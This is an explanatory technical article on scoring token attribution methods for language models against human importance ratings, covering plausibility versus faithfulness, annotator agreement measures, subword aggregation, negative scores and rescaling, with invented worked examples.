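# Scoring Token Attribution Methods Against Human Importance Ratings: Squared Error, Rank Agreement and Annotator Disagreement

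## What is compared: a method's scores and people's judgments

A large language model continues a passage of text, called the prompt, by computing a probability for every possible next piece of text, adding one piece, and repeating until it has produced a response. Token attribution methods estimate how much each part of the prompt influenced that response. An auditor might use one to check whether a model that gives legal advice reacts to facts it should ignore. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025), the answer to one legal prompt depended mostly on the alleged crime, while the answer to another was sensitive to the person's name.

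Two attribution methods can give quite different scores for the same prompt, so researchers need a way to judge them. It is hard to observe what a model relied on but fairly easy to ask people what they think is important, so researchers commonly have annotators rate the importance of each word and then measure how close a method's scores come to those ratings. Most of the difficulties with this test arise because the scores and the ratings are produced in very different ways.

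### Tokens and attribution scores

Before a language model processes a prompt, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. People rate words, so the units do not always match. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) plots scores for five models on a prompt that begins with the label "Passage" and later includes the label "Question". All five models' tokenizers split "Passage" into two tokens and kept "Question" whole, and "Question" received the higher score.

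An attribution score is the number a method assigns to an input token for its influence on a chosen model output. The most direct way to get one is to take the token away and see what changes. Shilpika and colleagues do this with probabilities. For a prompt *p*, a response *r* and the token at position μ, their score is

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\Pr(r \mid p \text{ with token } \mu \text{ masked})}$$

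Masking a token keeps its place in the prompt but discards its identity. The response's probability with the token masked is an average over every token in the vocabulary that could fill the place, weighted by each token's probability given the rest of the prompt. If a response has probability 0.02 with the token known and 0.002 with it masked, the score is the natural logarithm of their ratio, 10, which is about 2.3. The score is 0 if masking makes no difference and negative if masking makes the response more probable. These scores can therefore fall outside the range from 0 to 1, where annotators' ratings often lie.

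Gradient-based methods leave the prompt intact. They calculate how strongly the output would respond to a very small change in a token's embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent it. Integrated Gradients, which *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) describes as widely used, attributes a prediction relative to a baseline input.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. For a prompt, the tokens are the players, and a token's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution across all combinations of tokens. A prompt of six tokens has 64 subsets, and the number doubles with each further token, so *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) uses a sample of them. The method sends each shortened prompt to the model and uses weighted word counts to measure how similar the response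 is to the full prompt's response. A token's score is the average similarity when the token is present minus the average when it is absent. The method then normalises the scores so that they can be compared across prompts and models.

Every method also requires choosing which output to explain. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) offers separate gradient-based scores for how strongly the model predicts one particular next token, for the whole probability distribution over next tokens, and for the model's uncertainty. The same prompt token may matter a lot for one of these and little for another.

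Long responses make the decision harder. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, point out that words with the same meaning, such as "PC" and "computer", are alternatives for the same place in a response, that each word chosen has to fit both the grammar and the topic, and that a method could produce a separate set of scores for each token the model generates. If the prompt asks for a short poem about autumn, "autumn" might account for "leaves" in the second line, and "short" for the poem stopping after the fourth. An annotator who gives each prompt word a single number combines all these influences.

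### Human importance values

A human importance value is the score or rank that an annotator, following a given set of instructions, assigns to a word for its importance. The instructions are part of the definition because "important" has no fixed meaning unless they specify what the word is important for.

Kafle and Huenerfauth (2018) wanted to know which errors in automatic captions do the most harm to deaf and hard-of-hearing readers. In *A Corpus for Modeling Word Importance in Spoken Dialogue Transcripts*, they therefore defined a word's importance as the degree to which a reader would fail to understand a speaker's turn if the transcript dropped that word. Annotators scored each word from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. The scores for a turn did not have to add up to 1, so several words in it could all score 0.9.

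This definition is clear, but it concerns a human reader and doesn't mention a language model. An annotator who follows it reports how much a sentence would lose for a person, which may differ from how much a model's response would change. Annotators could be asked to guess the change in the response instead, but their ratings would then be predictions about a model rather than reports of what matters to a reader.

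People's judgments can be highlights or ranks as well as scores. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites a hate-speech benchmark, HateXplain, whose annotators highlighted the part of a text that could justify their own decision about it. A highlight gives each word a yes or no. *DMDIntel* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) uses ranks, in ordered lists of up to 20 words per text, without stop words (very common words such as "the"). One of its examples is a product review that twice describes a gift as expensive and ends by praising it as the best GPS so far. The list for that review is "best", "great", "gift", "husband", "gps". "Expensive" is missing and so has no rank, and a researcher cannot tell whether it came sixth or last.

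The reference is the set of values that researchers compare attribution scores against. Many papers call it "ground truth", which is misleading if readers take it to mean a record of what the model used, since the reference contains opinions about words. In Joshi and colleagues' study, those opinions came from GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, rather than from people. Two annotators ranked a sample of the texts to check its rankings.

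People can also judge explanations directly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), annotators rate generated explanations from 1 to 7, for instance on whether an explanation covers the most important reasons for a prediction. Researchers must collect new ratings of this kind for each new method, because the annotators have to see its output. Ratings of the words themselves do not depend on any method, so researchers can reuse them for any number of methods.

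### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation can be good because it is plausible or because it is faithful, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers must keep the two apart. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* defines the terms in much the same way, and adds that a plausible explanation seems coherent to its audience whether or not it is correct.

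For attribution scores, plausibility usually has a narrower meaning. Sarti and colleagues describe it as the alignment between a method's token scores and the input words that annotators identified as salient. One can calculate this alignment by comparing the method's scores with human importance values. But it leaves out some of what makes an explanation convincing, because a reader might accept scores that differ a lot from the ones they would have given.

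Suppose the model's answer in the legal-advice case depends on the person's name. A method that gives the name a high score is then faithful on that point. But annotators who believe that a name should have no bearing on legal advice will rate it near 0, so the method will score worse against their ratings than one that missed the name entirely.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. They argue that if people understood the model well enough to check the explanation, they would not need it.

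Plausibility and faithfulness are easy to confuse in practice. The abstract of *TokenSHAP* reports improvements in alignment with human judgments and in faithfulness, but neither of the paper's two experiments collects ratings from people. One checks how well sampling approximates the full calculation. The other inserts random words into prompts and tests whether the method gives them low scores. TokenSHAP scored the original words 0.033 higher on average than the inserted ones. Random scores also produced a gap of 0.017, where one would expect roughly zero, so the method's margin is less impressive than it looks. This test may also be closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness, because a person would expect stray words to score low. A stray word may well change a model's response, and in that case a faithful method should give it a high score.

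### An example with six words

In this invented example, the prompt is "Write a short poem about autumn" and each word is one token. Three annotators rate each word from 0 to 1, and each word's mean rating is the reference. Two attribution methods, P and Q, score the same words. The numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Word | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Mean (reference) | Method P | Method Q |
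|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| short | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| poem | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| about | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| autumn | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.8 |

In the reference, the words from most to least important are "autumn", "poem", "short", "Write", "about", "a". Method P ranks them in the same order, but its scores are small, with a top score of 0.25 where the annotators gave 1.0. Method Q's scores are about the right size, but its order is slightly wrong. It swaps three pairs of adjacent words, ranking "poem" above "autumn", "Write" above "short", and "a" above "about".

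Which method is closer to the annotators depends on the measure, even when both measures are calculated correctly from the same table. Root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between attribution scores and reference values, is 0.450 for P and 0.173 for Q. Lower is better, so Q is much closer by this measure. Spearman's coefficient measures rank agreement, and equals 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It is 1.00 for P and 0.83 for Q, so P is closer in rank order.

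The ranking of real systems can also depend on the measure. Kafle and Huenerfauth trained two neural networks to predict their annotators' values from the text. These networks predict people's judgments rather than explain another model, but the scoring problem is the same. One network chose among six bands of importance and the other produced a continuous number. The continuous network had the lower root mean squared error, 0.120 against 0.154, but the network that chose bands was better at putting words in the right band, with an F-score (a measure of classification performance) of 0.60 against 0.519.

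### The steps of the procedure

Comparing attribution scores with human judgments involves five steps. Papers often report the third in detail and the others only briefly, although a choice at any step can change which method ranks highest.

1. Collect the human values. The researcher writes instructions, decides whether annotators will score, rank or highlight the words, and decides how many people will see each text.

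2. Align the two sets of numbers. This means joining pieces of words back together, deciding what to do with negative scores, and deciding whether to rescale anything. The last decision matters a great deal to method P, whose only serious fault is that its numbers are small.

3. Score the match. Kafle and Huenerfauth used root mean squared error alongside other measures. Joshi and colleagues used rank-biased overlap, a similarity between two ranked lists that gives more weight to agreement near the top. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) used Spearman's coefficient to compare attribution methods with rankings from people and from GPT-4, found only weak correlations, and went on to count how many of the top-ranked words the lists had in common.

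4. Allow for noise. The three annotators above agree completely about "autumn" and "a", but their ratings for "short" run from 0.3 to 0.9. With three other annotators the mean for "short" could easily have been 0.5 or 0.7, and some of any method's error comes from this kind of accident.

5. Interpret the result. A close match is evidence of plausibility. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from the model itself, for example from erasure, a test that Jacovi and Goldberg describe: the researcher deletes the tokens with the highest scores and checks whether the model's decision changes.

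## How people are asked to rate or rank words, and how far they agree

Annotators could be asked how much a word matters to the meaning of the text, to the correct answer, or to the output of a particular model. The answers to these questions can differ for the same text.

Suppose a model has to label the review "The film is long, but I loved it" as positive or negative. "Film", "long" and "loved" all matter to the review's meaning, but only "loved" matters much to the correct label. The model's label might depend on "but", if deleting that word would change the label from positive to negative. Attribution methods try to measure how much each word matters to the model's label, while the annotators in the datasets below mostly judged how much it matters to the meaning or to the correct label.

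The difference is easy to miss when people and models do the same task. In *Patchwise Cooperative Game-based Interpretability Method for Large Vision-language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues used questions such as whether an image contains a snowboard. They divided each image into 144 patches and asked annotators to pick the three that had most influenced their own response. They then measured how close these were to the patches that most influenced a model's response. But a person might recognise the board, while a model might answer "yes" because of the snow. A faithful attribution method would then score lower for identifying the snow, as with the name in the legal-advice example.

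### Scores for every word

The scores that Kafle and Huenerfauth collected for their caption research are about meaning. Their annotators read one speaker's turn in a telephone conversation, along with the earlier conversation where there was any, and decided what the turn meant overall. To score a word, they then imagined a blank space in its place and considered how much trouble the other speaker would have in understanding the message. The guidelines described three bands:

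| Score | What happens if the word drops out |
|---|---|
| 0 to below 0.3 | Little of consequence |
| 0.3 to below 0.6 | The turn loses some important details |
| 0.6 to 1 | The message changes quite significantly |

The scale has 21 possible scores, in steps of 0.05, but the guidelines describe only three levels. Annotators have no rule for choosing between 0.70 and 0.75, so small differences probably depend largely on personal habit.

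Of the formats covered here, scores keep the most information because they record how much two words differ in importance as well as which matters more. They still lose information when words repeat each other. Annotators judge each word as if it alone had dropped out. In "See you Friday, that's Friday the 12th", losing either "Friday" would do little harm, so both might get low scores even though the listener needs one of them.

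The transcripts come from the Switchboard corpus, which contains about 2,400 telephone conversations. By September 2017 two annotators had scored over 25,000 tokens, and the first release, LATLab's *Corpus of Word Importance Annotations* (2017), covers 22 conversations. About 3,100 of the tokens have scores from both annotators, and the agreement figure is based on these. The rest, roughly seven in every eight, have a score from one annotator.

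That figure is a concordance correlation coefficient of 0.89, which Kafle and Huenerfauth consider acceptable for such a subjective task. For two annotators' scores *x* and *y*, the coefficient is

$$\rho_c = \frac{2\rho s_x s_y}{(\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2 + s_x^2 + s_y^2}$$

where ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the barred letters are the two means, and $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations. It equals 1 only if the two sets of scores are identical. Imagine a colleague who gives every word in the autumn-poem example exactly half of annotator 1's score. The ordinary correlation between them would still be 1, but their concordance would be only about 0.6, because both the means and the spreads differ.

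A high concordance can also come largely from words that are easy to score. Annotators 2 and 3 in that example have a concordance of 0.68 over all six words, but only 0.25 without "a" and "autumn", the two words on which they agree exactly. Telephone conversations contain plenty of words, such as "um" and "the", that almost anyone would score near 0, so two people could reach 0.89 over a whole transcript and still disagree quite often about the words in the middle of the scale.

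### Rankings of the top words

Osuský, Javorský and Bojar (2024), in *InsBERT*, asked much the same question about meaning. They found that scoring every word was very difficult for annotators, so they asked for a ranking instead. Their Word Importance Dataset contains 50 English texts of around 60 words each, ten each from news, literature, poetry, jokes and meeting transcripts. Three non-native speakers of English ranked the words in every text.

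Annotators clicked on words in order of importance, ranking at least one word and at most 10% of the words in the text. The researchers introduced the upper limit after early trials without one, in which annotators tended to go through the text selecting the main nouns and the verbs connecting them. To insert a word into the middle of a ranking, an annotator had to deselect every lower-ranked word and click on those words again. Osuský and colleagues think this encouraged more careful rankings, though it may also have discouraged annotators from correcting them.

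A ranking shows that one word is more important than another, but not by how much. The 10% limit discards far more information, because all the unranked words tie for last place. In the autumn-poem prompt, the limit would allow only one word. All three annotators would choose "autumn", so the data would not show their disagreement about "short".

To measure agreement on which words to select, the researchers treated each word as either selected or not selected and calculated Cohen's kappa. This coefficient compares how often two annotators agree with how often they would agree by chance:

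$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the proportion of words on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the proportion on which they would agree if each selected the same number of words at random. If two people each select 3 words out of 20 and have 2 in common, they agree on 18 of the 20 words, or 90%. They would agree on 74.5% by chance, because each leaves most words unselected, so kappa is 0.61. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

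The table gives kappa for each domain, averaged over the three pairs of annotators, along with two measures based on the selected words. The last column, average overlap, takes order into account. It compares two annotators' first choices, then their first two choices, and so on, and averages the proportion shared at each step.

| Domain | Cohen's kappa | Texts where a pair shared at least two selected words | Average overlap |
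|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | 0.260 | 53% | 0.257 |
| Poetry | 0.277 | 60% | 0.237 |
| News | 0.334 | 63% | 0.348 |
| Transcripts | 0.511 | 87% | 0.413 |
| Jokes | 0.565 | 100% | 0.474 |
| All | 0.393 | 73% | 0.346 |

Osuský and colleagues find the differences between domains intuitive. It is often clear which words make a joke funny, and speech in meetings is full of hesitations and false starts that nobody would select. With only ten texts in each domain, the small gap between literature and poetry could easily be due to chance, but the gap between literature and jokes is large.

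The researchers conclude that their annotators agreed more on which words were most important than on the order of those words. The average overlap of 0.346 doesn't establish this by itself, because two people who select different words will also have a low overlap, but a rough calculation supports it. If everyone used the full allowance of six words, a kappa of 0.393 means that two annotators typically had between two and three words in common. The average overlap would be about 0.27 if those shared words appeared at random places in both lists, and above 0.7 if they came at the top of both lists in the same order. The observed figure is much closer to the random one. A researcher who uses these rankings as a reference can therefore trust the set of top words more than their order.

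Osuský and Javorský (2024) warn in *Word Importance Dataset* that a bug in the annotation tool may have duplicated some rankings. Unless users remove the duplicates, averaging the rankings could count one annotator twice.

### Highlights that support an answer

Researchers usually combine highlighting with a classification task and ask annotators which parts of the text support the label, rather than which parts matter most to the overall meaning. They call the highlighted text a rationale.

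DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought together seven datasets with human rationales, including film reviews, claims to verify and questions about Wikipedia passages. They call a rationale sufficient if the highlighted text is enough to justify the label, and comprehensive if annotators marked all the supporting evidence. In the validation set of film reviews, the original highlights covered 7.45% of the text, while exhaustive highlights on a set of 50 reviews covered 19.10%. An attribution method that gives a high score to a sentence supporting the label may therefore score worse against the original highlights because the annotator stopped after finding enough evidence.

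*ERASER* reports Cohen's kappa for six datasets, with values from 0.618 to 0.854. The lowest was for BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, and the highest was for FEVER, where the task is to verify claims. In e-SNLI (0.743), annotators read two sentences and highlighted words to show whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The highlighting rules probably increased agreement, because when neither relation held, annotators could only highlight words in the second sentence and so automatically agreed about every word in the first.

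The other widely used set of highlights comes from *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020). Three crowdworkers labelled each of 20,148 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. If a majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three people highlighted the words that could justify the label. They highlighted an average of about 5.5 words per post, and posts in the dataset average about 23 words.

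Mathew and colleagues report agreement of 0.46 using Krippendorff's alpha, which is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between annotators and $D_e$ is the disagreement one would expect if the same values were assigned at random. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 at chance level. It is more flexible, since it works with any number of annotators, tolerates missing values and can use a measure of disagreement suited to categories, ranks or scores.

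The 0.46 appears to describe agreement on labels, because Mathew and colleagues give it directly after explaining how a majority vote decided each post's label. *Learning to Explain* (2026), however, lists it as agreement on highlights. Confusing the two makes little difference for *HateXplain*, where Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, report an alpha of 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlights. It would matter more for HateBRXplain, a Portuguese dataset with two expert annotators, where Muscato and colleagues report 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for highlights.

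Mathew and colleagues give a separate measure of agreement on highlights in an appendix. They divided the number of words that two annotators both highlighted by the number that at least one of them highlighted. The average was 0.54, against 0.36 for sets of five words chosen at random. The random figure is surprisingly high, since two random sets of five words from a post of average length would have an overlap of about 0.13. Short posts would raise the random average, but unless there are very many of them, the annotators may have done better relative to chance than the comparison suggests.

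Highlighting doesn't record differences in importance among the words an annotator marks, or among those they leave unmarked. Averaging three annotators' highlights gives each word a score of 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, but this score measures how many people thought the word worth marking, not how important they thought it was. A word that all three consider just relevant enough to mark gets 1. Many researchers instead keep only the words that a majority marked. Muscato and colleagues object that this hides disagreement, since a word that one annotator in three considered essential counts the same as a word that nobody marked.

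### Why agreement figures from different formats are not comparable

The figures of 0.89 for scores, 0.393 for rankings and 0.49 for highlights do not show that people agree best when they give scores. The autumn-poem example shows why. If each annotator had highlighted the words that they scored 0.5 or more, annotators 1 and 3 would both have highlighted "short", "poem" and "autumn", while annotator 2 would have highlighted "Write" instead of "short".

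| Pair of annotators | Concordance of scores | Kappa of highlights | Top word, under a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.90 | 0.33 | Same |
| 1 and 3 | 0.90 | 1.00 | Same |
| 2 and 3 | 0.68 | 0.33 | Same |

The three annotators' opinions about the six words are the same in each comparison, but the measured agreement differs. Annotator 1 has a concordance of 0.90 with each of the other two, but the kappas are 0.33 and 1.00. Under the 10% limit, all three agree completely.

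Agreement on real annotations also depends on what is compared. In *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024), three annotators marked errors in translated sentences. Krippendorff's alpha for the same markings was 0.466 when the researchers compared them token by token, but 0.306 when they compared the percentage of each sentence marked.

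Coefficients that correct for chance also depend on how many words people mark. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), raters looked for explicit references to a relationship between the user and the AI system. They agreed 95.57% of the time, but alpha was only 0.101. When nearly every item gets the same answer, chance agreement is very high, so a few disagreements can lower alpha sharply. Sparse highlights have the same problem. *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (2020) reports alphas of 0.16 and 0.08 for highlights that covered only 15% of the tokens, and cautions that alpha suits such data poorly because it treats highlighted and unhighlighted words symmetrically. Those annotators may have agreed more than the alphas suggest.

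Annotators agree more easily with a majority vote than with another person. In the autumn-poem example, kappa averages 0.56 between pairs of annotators and 0.78 between each annotator and the majority. For three of the *ERASER* datasets (BoolQ, the film reviews and e-SNLI), DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own vote. For the other three, members of the research team compared their own highlights with the existing ones. The *ERASER* figures are therefore not directly comparable with those for the Word Importance Dataset, even though both use Cohen's kappa on yes-or-no data. Instructions can also remove difficult cases. For example, Zhu and colleagues let annotators skip an image if too many patches seemed relevant for them to pick three.

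For numeric scores, researchers can also use the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from real differences between words:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{words}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{words}} + \sigma^2_{\text{annotators}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The annotator term covers people who score everything higher or lower than others. Some versions of the measure leave this term out, so an annotator who adds 0.2 to every score doesn't lower the result. Other versions apply to the mean of several annotators' scores rather than a single annotator's, and give a higher figure because averaging removes some of the error. A paper should specify which version it used, since the same scores could look mediocre under one and good under another.

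An agreement figure is therefore most useful for comparing annotators who worked on the same texts in the same format, and whose agreement was measured with the same coefficient. The domains in the Word Importance Dataset share a format and a coefficient, but their texts differ because the comparison is between domains.

### Why annotators disagree

Annotators can give a word different values because one of them made a mistake, they use the scale differently, they read the instructions differently, or they really disagree about the word. These causes have different remedies, but a low kappa doesn't show which one is responsible.

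Slips include misreadings, wrong clicks and lapses of attention. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a check on the labels in *HateXplain*. Two researchers with experience in hate speech detection reviewed the 597 posts, out of 1,922, where a model's prediction differed from the dataset's label. They considered 335 of the labels problematic, including some "normal" labels on posts that contained derogatory language about an identity group. Some of these may not be slips, because the reviewers also counted inconsistent decisions about where offensive speech becomes hateful, which may be differences of opinion. The share of problematic labels is also a poor estimate for the whole dataset, since the reviewers only looked at posts where the model's prediction differed. Adding annotators helps with slips, since several people are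 unlikely to make the same one.

Differences in how people use a scale are more systematic. One annotator may rarely go above 0.7 while another gives 1.0 freely. Similarly, some people highlight more text than others. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), two legal experts highlighted the facts in court cases that were relevant to particular articles of law. One marked 485 words on average and the other 373. Kappa was between 0.2 and 0.4 for half of the 76 combinations of case and article, and below 0.2 for another 25, so even experts did not agree closely. Some of that disagreement must come from the difference in length, because the extra words one person marks always count as disagreements. Bands like those of Kafle and Huenerfauth help people use a scale in the same way. Rankings avoid the problem because each person can put only one word first.

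Annotators may disagree because the instructions are unclear. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) attributes low agreement in a study of evaluative language partly to guidelines that did not say whether to look for explicit attitudes, implied ones or both. Annotators could interpret this differently and still follow the guidelines correctly. In the study of crime stories, participants marked different words when asked about the reader's perception of a suspect's guilt than when asked about the author's belief. An instruction that only asked which words were important for guilt would have mixed the two sets.

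People may also agree on an answer for different reasons. In *LiTEx* (2025), two annotators received 201 items from e-SNLI, each with the correct label and a written explanation, and highlighted the words that supported the explanation. Their overlap with each other was 0.889, but their overlaps with the original e-SNLI highlights were only 0.659 and 0.712. The pair worked from the same explanation and under the same instructions, which probably accounts for much of their agreement. The lower figures suggest that people vary in where they begin and end a highlight, even when they have the same reason in mind. More precise instructions would reduce this kind of disagreement, but more annotators would not, because if half of them read an instruction one way and half the other, the average would be a value that neither group intended.

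The remaining cause of disagreement is a real difference of judgment. Annotator 3 gives "short" a 0.9 and annotator 2 gives it a 0.3, and both could defend their score. Annotator 3 might think a long poem fails the request completely, while annotator 2 would be happy with it.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for differences of this kind in *HateXplain*. They took posts that some annotators had labelled hateful and others offensive, and compared the highlights. The average overlap was 0.586 for annotators who chose different labels and 0.568 for those who chose the same label, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. If the disagreement came from misreading, one would expect annotators with different labels to highlight different words. Muhumuza and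 colleagues conclude that these annotators mostly saw the same evidence but had different thresholds for what counts as hateful.

This is plausible, but the way the highlights were collected weakens the case for it. Mathew and colleagues describe annotators as justifying their own decision in one place and the post's final label in another, and they mention that the person who highlighted a post was not always one of those who had labelled it. If annotators were justifying the final label, we would expect similar highlights whatever they had chosen themselves. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that, with three annotators per post, they cannot separate different thresholds from noise, since a two-to-one split could still come from one person misreading the post.

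Asking the same annotators to rate the same words again a few weeks later would help separate these causes. A slip would probably not happen twice, so if annotator 3 gave "short" a 0.9 both times, the score would reflect either a real opinion or a consistent reading of the instructions. The researcher could find out which by asking the annotator to explain the score.

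## Putting attribution scores and human values on the same scale

Suppose an annotator rates the word "ailments" 0.7, and an attribution method gives its three tokens scores of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.10. Before calculating an error, a researcher has to combine the three scores into one. They also have to decide how to handle negative scores, and whether a 0.4 from the method means the same as a 0.4 from the annotator.

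### Joining the pieces of a word

The scores above are invented, but the split comes from *More Than Words* (2021), where a tokenizer divides "ailments" into "ai", "lm" and "ents". If the phrase is "chronic ailments", and "chronic" is a single token with a score of 0.30, the rule for combining the pieces' scores determines which word ranks as more important.

| Rule | Score for "ailments" | Higher than "chronic"? |
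|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.60 | Yes |
| Maximum | 0.40 | Yes |
| Average | 0.20 | No |
| First piece | 0.10 | No |

Adding the scores of a word's pieces makes most sense when the scores are shares of a total. In *DePass* (2025), for example, the raw scores add up exactly to the output's logit, the number a model computes for a token before converting it to a probability, and adding pieces together leaves that total unchanged. But if scores cannot be negative, an extra piece can never lower the sum, so adding favours rare words and names, which tokenizers tend to split.

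Averaging has the opposite bias, because it dilutes a high score on a single piece. *DePass* shows "Catalonia" as "Catal" and "onia", and suggests that a high score on one piece can indicate what triggers the model's memory of the whole word. Taking the maximum keeps that high score, but a word in three pieces has three chances of getting one by accident. Using the first piece's score is simple, but the result depends on where the tokenizer splits the word.

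Papers differ in how they combine the scores of a word's pieces. *More Than Words* averages them, and *PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds them. *Learning to Explain* and *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) take the maximum. Some evidence suggests the choice makes little difference, since *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) found the same overall trend with sums and maximums. However, that study combined tokens into whole worked examples within a prompt. Adding benefits examples of similar length about equally, but words range from one piece to several, so the finding may not apply to them.

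If a word's pieces are redundant, no rule for combining their scores will recover the word's importance. A model can probably still guess "ailments" when only "lm" is masked, so all three pieces might score near 0 even though the word matters. Masking the whole word avoids this problem. TokenSHAP allows it because Horovicz and Goldshmidt designed it to accept substrings as well as tokens.

The human values may also need to be combined. Chiang and Lee's annotators labelled "do" and "n't" as separate items. If a model's tokenizer splits the same word into "don" and "'t", the pieces don't line up, and the researcher can compare the two sets of values only for "don't" as a whole.

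### Scores below zero

Suppose a model labels the earlier review, "The film is long, but I loved it", as positive. A method gives "loved" 0.8, "film" 0 and "long" −0.4. The score for "long" is negative because the word pushes the model towards the negative label. The table shows the scores after three ways of handling the sign, each followed by min-max scaling, which sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1.

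| Treatment | "loved" | "film" | "long" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take absolute values | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Clip negative scores to zero | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the sign | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

If a word pushes against the output, taking absolute values treats it as just as important as a word that pushes equally hard for the output. Clipping treats it the same as a word with no influence. Keeping the sign puts it below a word with no influence, which is why "film" gets 0.33.

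The right treatment depends on the annotators' instructions. Kafle and Huenerfauth's annotators scored how much a word contributes to the message, and they would probably have given "long" a fairly high score, so absolute values suit ratings like theirs. Chiang and Lee asked annotators, among other things, to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident of the reviewer's sentiment. Removing "long" would, if anything, make them more confident, so clipping suits those ratings better. Probably no instruction would justify the 0.33 for "film".

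Some methods lose the sign before the researcher sees a score. Gradient-based methods can produce a separate number for each dimension of a token's embedding, and *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares two ways of combining them, the mean and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). Only the mean can be negative. If an embedding had two dimensions, with scores of 0.5 and −0.5, the mean would be 0 and the norm about 0.71. Sarti and colleagues use norms for their gradient scores, and so do Chiang and Lee. Chiang and Lee describe the scores from all five of their methods as positive, but one method, occlusion, subtracts one logit from another, so its scores can be negative.

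Ignoring the sign can also change whether a method passes other tests. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) discusses a check that randomises a model's parameters to see whether the attribution scores change. It cites work in which Integrated Gradients failed this check with unsigned scores and passed it with signed ones.

A researcher who takes absolute values also has to decide whether to do so before or after adding a word's pieces together. Pieces scored 0.3 and −0.3 add up to 0, or to 0.6 if the absolute values are taken first. *TopEx* (2023) joins the pieces first and takes absolute values later, when it combines a word's values across a dataset.

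*AttributionLab* (2023) keeps the sign by dividing positive scores by the highest score and negative scores by the absolute value of the lowest, so that all scores fall between −1 and 1. This keeps zero in place but loses the relative size of positive and negative scores. In the film review, "long" would become −1, as strong as "loved", although its original score was half the size.

### Rescaling the scores

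*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, treats rescaling as necessary for many metrics because attribution methods use different units. The table shows five ways to rescale a prompt's scores $a_1, \dots, a_n$, where $\bar{a}$ is their mean and $s$ their standard deviation. The last two columns give the root mean squared error of methods P and Q on the autumn-poem prompt after rescaling the scores and the reference in the same way.

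| Rescaling | New score | What it destroys | RMSE, P | RMSE, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $a_i$ | Nothing | 0.450 | 0.173 |
| Min-max | $\dfrac{a_i - \min a}{\max a - \min a}$ | The units, and the position of zero unless the lowest score is 0 | 0.041 | 0.173 |
| Sum to one | $\dfrac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j}$ | The total influence | 0.015 | 0.060 |
| Standardising | $\dfrac{a_i - \bar{a}}{s}$ | The average, the spread and the position of zero | 0.096 | 0.484 |
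| Dividing by the root mean square | $\dfrac{a_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j a_j^2}}$ | The overall size | 0.067 | 0.288 |
| Ranks | 1 + the number of higher scores | All distances between scores | 0 | 1.000 |

The units differ from row to row, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Q is better than P in the first row and worse in all the others.

P's scores run from 0 to 0.25, so min-max scaling multiplies them by four, giving 0.4, 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.2 and 1.0. These match the reference except for "about", which is 0.2 instead of 0.1. Q's scores already run from 0 to 1 and do not change. The scaling cuts P's error from 0.450 to 0.041, so P now has a lower error than Q.

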